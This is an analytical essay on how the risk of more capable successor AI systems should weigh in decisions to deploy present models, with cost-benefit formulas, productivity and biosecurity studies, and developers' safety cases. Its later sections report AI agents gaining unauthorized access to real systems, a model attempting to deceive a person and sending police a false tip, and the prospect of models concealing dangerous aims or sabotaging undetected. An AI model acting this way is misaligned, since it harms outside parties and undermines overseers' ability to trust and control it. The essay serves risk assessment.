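# Present and Successor AI Systems in Arguments about Deployment Risk

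## The argument and its premises

Deploying an AI model means putting it to use. The company that built the model usually decides whether it is safe enough to deploy, and sometimes a government does as well. Many people who take part in these decisions accept that the model under consideration will do more good than harm, but still think danger should dominate the decision because they expect the serious danger to come from the more capable models that will follow. In this argument, the *present system* is the model whose release or continued use is being decided. A *successor system* is a later, more capable model that its developer is planning, training or already running internally.

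### Models, releases and safety frameworks

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release their models in generations. *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* (2024), an article in The Decoder, summarises an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how a model is developed. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of data, which can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, people score the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they scored well. Staff and outside groups then test the model for safety problems. Amodei also said that a model's "intelligence" and "personality" can change unpredictably from one version to the next. This makes it harder to predict what a new model will be like from an old one.

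A successor is usually more capable because its developer has used more computation and found better methods. In *Close the Gates* (2023, revised September 2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 100 million over ten years. The generations also overlap. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was still updating the models it had on sale while it prepared to pretrain the next one, and it then postponed the start of pretraining from November to January, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A decision about one model therefore tends to be made when the next is already planned.

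Forms of deployment differ in how much control the developer keeps. In external deployment, the company lets outsiders use the model, typically through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on machines the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, add restrictions or withdraw the model. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or help train other models, and the public may not know about it. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, 2024) relayed a claim from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it back and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it did sell. The reason for holding the model back is in dispute, because Bloomberg had reported disappointing results from large training runs at Anthropic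 and its rivals. An open-weight release is the hardest to reverse, because the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run, alter and share copies that nobody can recall.

Since September 2023 developers have also been publishing frontier safety frameworks, in which each company states the safeguards it will require for particular capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. A company usually picks a route to severe harm, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability a model would need to enable that harm. It then tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must protect the weights better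 against theft and the model better against misuse, or else hold the model back. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

Under OpenAI's thresholds for biology, a model is at the "High" level if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological threat, and at "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

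These documents distinguish between present and successor systems. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined one safety level for the "current system" and one for the "next level of risk", and Anthropic promised to define each further level before models reached it. In May 2025, Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, a model at the higher level, without the detailed warning-sign tests for the level above that. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy in October 2024, and that the current policy did state capability thresholds for the next level.

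### Two questions in one decision

A company about to release a model can ask whether that model will do more good than harm while people use it. It can also ask whether the release will make the next model come sooner, and whether the safeguards around that next model will be better or worse as a result. Test results and experience with users help a great deal with the first question but much less with the second, which requires a forecast about competitors, investors and research.

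A little notation shows how the two fit together. Let *N* be the net benefit of the present system, *L* the loss if its successor caused a catastrophe, and Δ*p* the amount by which the release raises the probability of that catastrophe. Leaving other effects aside, the release is worthwhile if

*N* > Δ*p* × *L*.

With invented figures of 1 for *N* and 100,000 for *L*, a one-in-100,000 increase in the probability of catastrophe cancels the whole benefit of a release, even if the model itself never hurts anybody.

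The formula does not include the total probability of catastrophe. A successor could be very dangerous and still have no bearing on today's decision, if that decision does not affect it. Δ*p* can also be negative. If a release leads to better safeguards for the next model, the same concern about the successor is a reason to release.

### The premises

Step by step, the argument goes as follows.

1. The present system is a net benefit: its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, including harms that are unlikely but very large.
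2. Catastrophic harm needs capabilities that present systems lack or barely have.
3. A present system's record is limited evidence about its successor.
4. Capability grows quickly relative to safeguards.
5. Releasing the present system affects when the successor arrives and how well guarded it is.

Therefore the successor's risk should weigh most in the decision about the present system.

The first two premises identify where the danger lies, but the word "barely" creates a slight tension between them. If a present system has almost enough skill for a catastrophe, its own expected harms start to rise and premise 1 needs a new defence. Amodei (2026) wrote from roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, responding to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves). Nobody was hurt and the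 economic damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same faults and more ability might be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is only a forecast, but it shows how small the gap between premises 1 and 2 can become.

Premise 3 rules out inferring that the next model is probably safe because the last few were. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a version of this point on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that developers who react to problems as they come up will not have done enough, partly because it is so hard to measure whether an AI system is safe. Premise 3 still allows that past models provide some evidence, though limited. Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, whereas studying the risks of alignment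 (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) in the models of 2023 felt to him like doing human psychology on bacteria. On this view, a model's value as evidence depends on how closely it resembles its successor, and that value has been rising.

Without premise 4, one could accept the earlier premises and still wait to add safeguards until the dangerous model arrives. Amodei has argued that safeguards added then may come too late. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move at their own speed. Premise 5 connects the argument to the decision at hand. Under premise 5, Δ*p* is not zero, which the conclusion requires.

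### Where the argument comes from

Karnofsky called a precursor of this argument "the deployment problem". A developer may be close to building an extremely powerful AI system that might be dangerous, and must decide what to do. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Racing through a minefield* that moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one instead.

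His longer treatment, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, considers an imaginary company, "Magma", that expects to be able to build a transformative system within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy one. In the first phase, Magma has no system it can trust. It works on alignment and security and makes deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race. In the second phase, it has systems that are both powerful and, as far as it can tell, safe. It deploys them to reduce what Karnofsky calls "inaction risk", the risk that others deploy powerful systems with harmful aims, and uses them for research towards more advanced systems. The world reaches a period of low risk from misaligned AI only after that, perhaps after several rounds of safe systems helping to build stronger ones.

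Two of the argument's premises already appear in Karnofsky's discussion of Magma, although Magma's difficulty begins with a system that is itself dangerous, rather than a harmless model with a harmful successor. Karnofsky comes close to premise 3 when he doubts that anyone will "solve" alignment at a single moment and expects a series of alignment problems for systems with different capabilities. His second phase depends on a reversed form of premise 5, in which deploying a safe system is supposed to make later ones safer. He also recognizes that a developer may be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it acts first, and he wants a high bar for taking a real risk of catastrophe on those grounds.

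The argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

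The signatories did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, and they said expressly that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and society to enjoy a "long AI summer" with them. They proposed restricting training rather than release, which has the advantage of covering models that developers never intend to release.

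More than 31,000 people signed the proposal. The Decoder listed among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Signatories could therefore agree on the remedy without agreeing on how capable the models were. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. By September 2026 he thought there was one, and he was asking for a slower pace himself.

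### Who accepts which premises

Nobody has to take the five as a package, and hardly anyone does.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the open letter, states the first two premises plainly. It says that today's systems will create tremendous value, with risks in line with those of other internet technologies, and that the systems of concern will have power beyond any technology yet created. But it draws the opposite conclusion, that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Premise 5 makes the difference. The exemption is sensible if releasing a modest model has no effect on the powerful one, but it leaves out part of the danger if such releases fund the powerful model or speed up rivals.

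In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei partly concedes premise 5. He says that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practice, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, he values the benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, other than the economic and social ones. But Mowshowitz does not believe that the same care will be enough later, and he thinks Anthropic's racing leads others to race.

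Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that successor systems are dangerous but doubts that companies can contain the danger by delaying one model at a time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimate comes from his group's model, which he thinks somewhat underestimates the resulting delay. He would instead pause AI research and development.

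Others disagree much earlier in the argument. In *Two failure modes of emerging technologies*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf supported the pause of 2023 but denied that general AI was near. He thought the problem was people's inflated idea of what the existing systems were. This view challenges premise 1 and makes the remaining premises much less urgent. The natural opponents of premise 4 are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points to fields such as criminal risk and insurance prediction, where institutions mostly still use simple statistical models rather than modern AI methods. Adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, and a major reason is safety, since complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might operate. This is good evidence about cautious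 institutions, but weaker evidence about an AI company that uses its own model to build the next one, or a criminal with an open-weight copy, because neither has to wait for outside validation. A developer may reject premise 5 in its own case by counting only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals already offer.

The five premises cover the successor's risk but not its benefits, which are also disputed. Aguirre thinks humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems at about the level of those he knew in 2024, so it would lose little by giving up their successors. He considers the risks of systems at that level large but potentially manageable. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right and the cures depend on successor systems, every year of delay would mean more deaths, which the decision should also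 take into account.

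## Whether present systems are a net benefit

Premise 1 is that a present system does more good than harm. Testing it means adding up very different kinds of harm. People can count cases of bad advice and faulty code, which turn up every day, but they have to use judgement to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because no AI system has yet caused one.

### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the benefit that people can expect from a system over a year, *H* the ordinary harm they can expect from it, *p* the probability that it causes a catastrophe in that year, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. The net benefit is then

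*N* = *B* − *H* − *p* × *C*.

*N* is positive as long as

*p* < (*B* − *H*) / *C*.

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. If the actual probability is higher, the system does more harm than good in expectation, even if it is useful on most days.

Some invented figures show how low the break-even probability can be. Suppose 500 million people use a model and each gains $100 a year, so that *B* is $50 billion, and ordinary harms come to $10 billion, leaving a net gain of $40 billion. If the catastrophe would kall all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, then *C* is $8 quadrillion and the break-even probability is 1 in 200,000. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $800 billion a year, twenty times the net gain. A lesser catastrophe that killed ten million people would cost $10 trillion at the same value per life, and the break-even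 probability would be 1 in 250.

Nobody knows *p*, and that makes the test harder to pass. Suppose an assessor thinks *p* for the worst catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000. The lower figure is below the break-even level, but the average of the two is about 1 in 20,000, which is ten times the break-even level. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the higher figure, so a developer can't pass the test just by showing that the risk is probably tiny.

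### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest family members. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver suggests jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with the choice facing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over whether to release GPT-5. The essay is dated the day before OpenAI released the model.

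The taxi is an easy case for the formula. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose about 21 million minutes by dying, so saving five minutes justifies at most a roughly 1 in 4 million risk of death. The risk the driver proposes is more than 40,000 times larger.

Häggström points out three differences between the driver's case and Altman's. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but no reliable estimate exists for a new AI model. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver asks for permission, whereas Altman has asked few people, if any. Häggström thinks each difference means Altman should be even more careful than the driver.

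His point about the stakes is the least convincing, because the break-even probability depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss, not on the size of either. The break-even probability for the invented model above is about twenty times the taxi's. The lack of a figure for *p* is a better reason for caution, because even a small chance that *p* is high adds a lot to the expected loss.

Häggström would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, since he thinks crossing a street is more likely to set off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The invented model would still be a net benefit at this level of risk, with an expected loss of $8 billion against a gain of $40 billion. Häggström does not conclude from the multiplication alone that such a risk is forbidden. Decision theorists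 have argued since Pascal's wager about whether to trust the result of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and he does not claim to have settled the question.

Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, on the grounds that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require each to carry no more than about 0.06%. A developer that judges models one at a time can therefore stay within its limit every time and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

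Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. That estimate covers the whole course of AI development, including systems that do not exist yet, so it cannot serve as *p* for GPT-5 alone. The Future of Life Institute more plainly placed the danger in later systems when it called GPT-5's launch "a dangerous step toward OpenAI's stated goal of building superintelligence" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Why AI can't be trusted for mission-critical work yet*). One can agree with that and still think GPT-5 itself was a net benefit.

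Consent raises a separate problem, because the formula adds one person's gain to another's loss. A release could have a positive *N* and still endanger people who never use the model and never agreed to the risk. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. Häggström accepts that large engineering projects can't work this way, since giving everyone a veto would stop nearly all of them. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Under that rule, not knowing *p* counts against a release.

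### Measured benefits

The simplest case for deployment is that existing models are already good enough for companies to turn into useful products without making them much larger. People can use them to create pictures and music, search a growing mass of media, or learn a subject at their own level. They seem neither able nor inclined to take over the world, since they mostly do what people tell them. They might still give criminals ideas or flood the internet with poor material, and there is some chance that a model could modify itself to become more intelligent. But they also help people who defend against misuse, and the benefits look much larger than the harms. On this view, careful companies deserve encouragement, especially if careless ones would otherwise take their place.

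Even supporters of this case have reason to be unsure about its long-term effects, because success with small models might draw companies away from large ones or attract investment into larger and riskier ones. Expecting the more hopeful outcome is a guess about premise 5. The claims about present systems are easier to check, and researchers have begun by studying the benefits to programmers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

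The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their more cautious main estimate was 1.46 times the earlier output. Only about 12% came at adoption, and the rest came as developers used the tools more.

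The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the more productive ones may have used it more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also say their results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and had many new projects, which showed the largest gains.

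In the same study, as the amount of code grew, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

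A wider sample suggests that this company was not an exception, though the pattern elsewhere is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of the measured speed may therefore come from checking less, which defers some of the downside to the future, and *H* ought to include it.

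More code also does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, to reduce the chance that the comparison group was privately using AI. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

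The gains were smaller closer to the finished product. Developers worked on 50% more projects but made 30% more software releases. The release figure leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Developers published more new apps across four large app marketplaces from 2025 onwards, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces.

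Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let *x* be the amount of code relative to before, hold human effort fixed, and give the two equal weight. Output at one stage of production is then

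(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do the rest. The full model links several such stages, and the gain can shrink again at each.

These results exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. They also don't establish why the new apps found so few users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Earlier tools seem to have had a much smaller effect. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a 3.6% productivity gain by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for a larger share of their code.

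So *B* is very probably positive in software, but well below what the volume of code suggests. For premise 1, this gap matters less than the uncertainty about *p*. If the net everyday gain from a model were 30 units instead of 180, the break-even probability would fall by a factor of six. The two guesses at *p* in the earlier example differed by a factor of a hundred, and better productivity studies would not narrow that range.

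### Help for would-be attackers

AI could contribute to a catastrophe by helping people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the skill. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but that does not show that they can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

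The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

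The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, with the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every step, even when they did not finish. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

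This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weaker evidence about anyone else. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, many never showed the models an image of their work, and experts may be better at spotting a wrong answer. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. Developers rate the biological risk of their own newer models, mostly without a trial like this.

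Estimating *p* from such a result also requires knowing how likely an attack would be without AI. Suppose, generously, that a 1.42-fold improvement on a laboratory task makes a successful attack 1.42 times as likely, and that the attack causes the invented $10 trillion pandemic. If the chance of an attack without AI were 1 in 10,000 a year, the models would add an expected loss of $420 million a year, a small part of the $40 billion gain. If that chance were 1 in 100, they would add $42 billion, which is more than the gain. Laboratory trials can't measure this chance, because it depends on how many people want to attempt an attack and what other obstacles they face.

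### Agents on real systems

The claim that models mostly do what people tell them has held up less well. In several cases in 2026, AI agents acted on real outside systems without authorization, including in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained access to three outside organizations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). In September, OpenAI said that its agents had accessed some data on US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

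More cases came out in October. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person. Anthropic said it was very difficult to steer the model away from the attack, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people. A smaller Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a filter marked the tip as spam.

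ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October, says the company judged the incidents' effects on the outside world to be minor. It also says that Anthropic decided to cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked, which suggests that the company did not regard the incidents as trivial.

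Counted as ordinary harm, these cases add little to *H*, so premise 1 can still be true, although they do rule out the stronger claim that present systems are harmless. Most of the incidents happened during tests or in the companies' own work, so they are better evidence about developers running agents internally than about customers using finished products. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often agents behaved as they should, and Anthropic and OpenAI were looking harder for problems after July than before.

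The Associated Press notes that some critics of the industry blame the companies' poor security rather than any tendency in the models. This distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but less for estimating *p*, because the risk depends on the model and its surroundings together, and people will also use agents on badly secured systems after a release.

The incidents affect the estimate of *p* more than that of *H*, because they weaken one reason for thinking *p* is small. A system may be safe because it will not do something or because it cannot. If an agent has already crossed a boundary, the damage may have been limited only by its lack of skill, its target's defences or luck. At least one case points the other way. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model broke off an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic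 called this a good sign but said it needed more tests before drawing firm conclusions.

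## Why a good record may not carry over to the next system

The incidents of 2026 did little damage, but perhaps only because the agents lacked the skill to do more. If so, a more skilled successor could do much more damage, even if it misbehaves less often.

### Frequency, damage and access

The expected harm from a model's bad actions over a year is roughly

*E* = *f* × *d* × *a*,

where *f* is the number of times the model acts badly, *d* is the damage that one such action would do if nothing stood in its way, and *a* is the share of that damage that the model's access allows. A model that can only answer questions has a low *a*. An agent that holds passwords and can change a company's code without review has a high one.

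Suppose a present system acts badly 100 times a year, each bad action could do $10,000 of damage, and the system's access allows a fifth of that damage to happen. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. Its successor acts badly only 50 times a year, but its greater skill raises the potential damage to $50,000 per action. With the same access, the expected harm is $500,000 a year, 2.5 times as much, even though there are half as many incidents. To get back to $200,000, the developer would have to cut the bad actions to 20 a year or restrict access so that it allows 8% of the potential damage instead of 20%.

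Access probably won't stay the same, though. People tend to give a model more access when it does useful work and causes little trouble. If the successor's access share doubled to 40%, partly because of the good record, the expected harm would be $1 million.

Multiplying averages can also understate the harm. A model might misbehave mostly on long, difficult tasks, and those may be the tasks for which people give it the most access.

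Anthropic used a similar breakdown in its August 2026 risk report. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment (excluding honest mistakes) occurs by the expected harm if it does, and then by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. That is a fair objection to calculating risk with the equation, but it is still useful for sorting evidence, because a count of past incidents bears mainly on *f*, whereas the worry about successors is mainly about *d* and *a*.

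### A better-behaved model with a higher risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected customers, appeared to be more aligned than any of its earlier models but posed a higher risk than any of them because it was more capable. It rated the overall risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable serious harm as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

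Anthropic made the comparison without numbers, so readers can't tell whether the risk rose slightly or many times over. Its claim that the risk rose is more credible than a claim that it fell would have been, because a developer has little to gain from announcing that its best-behaved model is also its riskiest.

Anthropic expects that it would probably rate the risk higher again if it built a much more capable model with the same observed tendencies. The risk would therefore grow if safeguards didn't improve. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of the potential harm, and the potential harm rises fivefold with each generation. To keep the remaining harm constant, safeguards would have to stop 98% in the next generation and 99.6% in the one after.

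Anthropic concludes that it must "accelerate" its progress on mitigations, but this example doesn't support a claim that strong. A steady fivefold improvement in each generation would keep up with a steady fivefold growth in potential harm. Mythos Preview is better evidence for the need to accelerate, because alignment had improved and the risk still went up, so the earlier pace of improvement was too slow. Anthropic sees no fundamental barrier to going faster, but says that success is far from guaranteed.

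### The continuity argument

A developer about to release a new model has no record for it yet. It can instead make a continuity argument, inferring from the good records of similar earlier models that the new one is probably safe too.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, uses the record of Claude Opus 4.5 to assess its successor, Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. People had used Opus 4.5 very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. If Opus 4.5 had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it saw none. Opus 4.6 came out of similar training and was not dramatically more capable, so it was unlikely to have such goals either.

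Anthropic called the argument "not a fully general form of argument". Nobody can use it to show in advance that all future models will be safe. It requires experience with an earlier model that had similar training, was not much less capable, and showed no serious warning signs even though many people were looking for them.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the similarity. Let *s* be the probability that the new model is similar enough for the old record to apply. Let *r*₁ be the probability of a catastrophe if it is, and *r*₂ the probability if it isn't. The overall probability is

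*s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₂.

Suppose, using invented values, that *r*₁ is 1 in 1,000,000 and *r*₂ is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000 if *s* is 99%, and about 1 in 1,000 if *s* is 90%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the record doesn't apply. Another year of good behaviour from the old model would lower only *r*₁, so it would hardly change the total.

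Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Because the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between earlier releases, Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight than before. It kept the argument because it thought the aspects of development that matter most for alignment still showed enough continuity. This distinction is sensible, since two models can differ a great deal in skill and still have learned their habits in the same way. But outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's judgment, because the company redacted some of the supporting material to protect its intellectual property.

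The jump also weakened some experimental evidence. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained misaligned models to see how easily misalignment arises. They found that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce a model with consistent or subtle bad aims. However, they had used models no more advanced than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic wrote that the greater capability of Mythos Preview "significantly limits" its confidence that the finding still holds.

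Continuity can fail even between two equally skilled models, for example if someone corrupts the second one's training data. A model could also, in principle, have dangerous aims but hold back for months to avoid getting caught, in which case a clean record would be no evidence of safety. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, reasoning that they could not have held back that long without revealing their aims at some point. The continuity argument therefore depends on earlier models having been unable to hide such aims consistently. If Mythos Preview or a successor is better at concealment, its clean record will be weaker evidence about the model after it.

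### Inability arguments

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind for an AI model, an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer lists the abilities a model would need to cause the harm and tests whether this model has them.

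An inability argument applies premise 2 to a single model: the model is safe because it lacks the skills needed to cause a catastrophe. This argument does not depend on what the model is inclined to do. In the formula, if *d* is close to zero, *f* can be almost anything.

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software around the model, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. If the model has acquired significantly more dangerous abilities by then, the developer must go beyond repeating the tests and argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use those abilities to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for such systems.

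Anthropic's first assessment of this type relied partly on the model's limited abilities. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and also that it lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection. They did not consider these points sufficient on their own, so they went through the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

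A new model can have the same limitation as its predecessor. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on the model's limited capacity to reason without writing its reasoning down, which would make a complicated secret plan hard to carry out. Anthropic measured this capacity with mathematics problems that the model had to answer immediately. Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at many other things, but when the prompt repeated the problem five times, both models solved half of the problems that take a person about 3.3 minutes.

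A model's inability to carry out an attack can also disappear faster than test scores suggest. If an attack has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. A developer testing single steps would see only a modest improvement from each model to the next. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model has only one try at each. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better.

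This makes premise 2 hard to rely on near the boundary. If a present system fails at the whole task, that is good evidence that it is safe now, but the system may need only a few more percentage points of reliability at each step to succeed.

### How METR tested an inability argument

The second argument in Anthropic's February 2026 assessments concerned automated research. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) held that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other important fields. The company's benchmark was its own entry-level researchers, whom the model could not yet replace.

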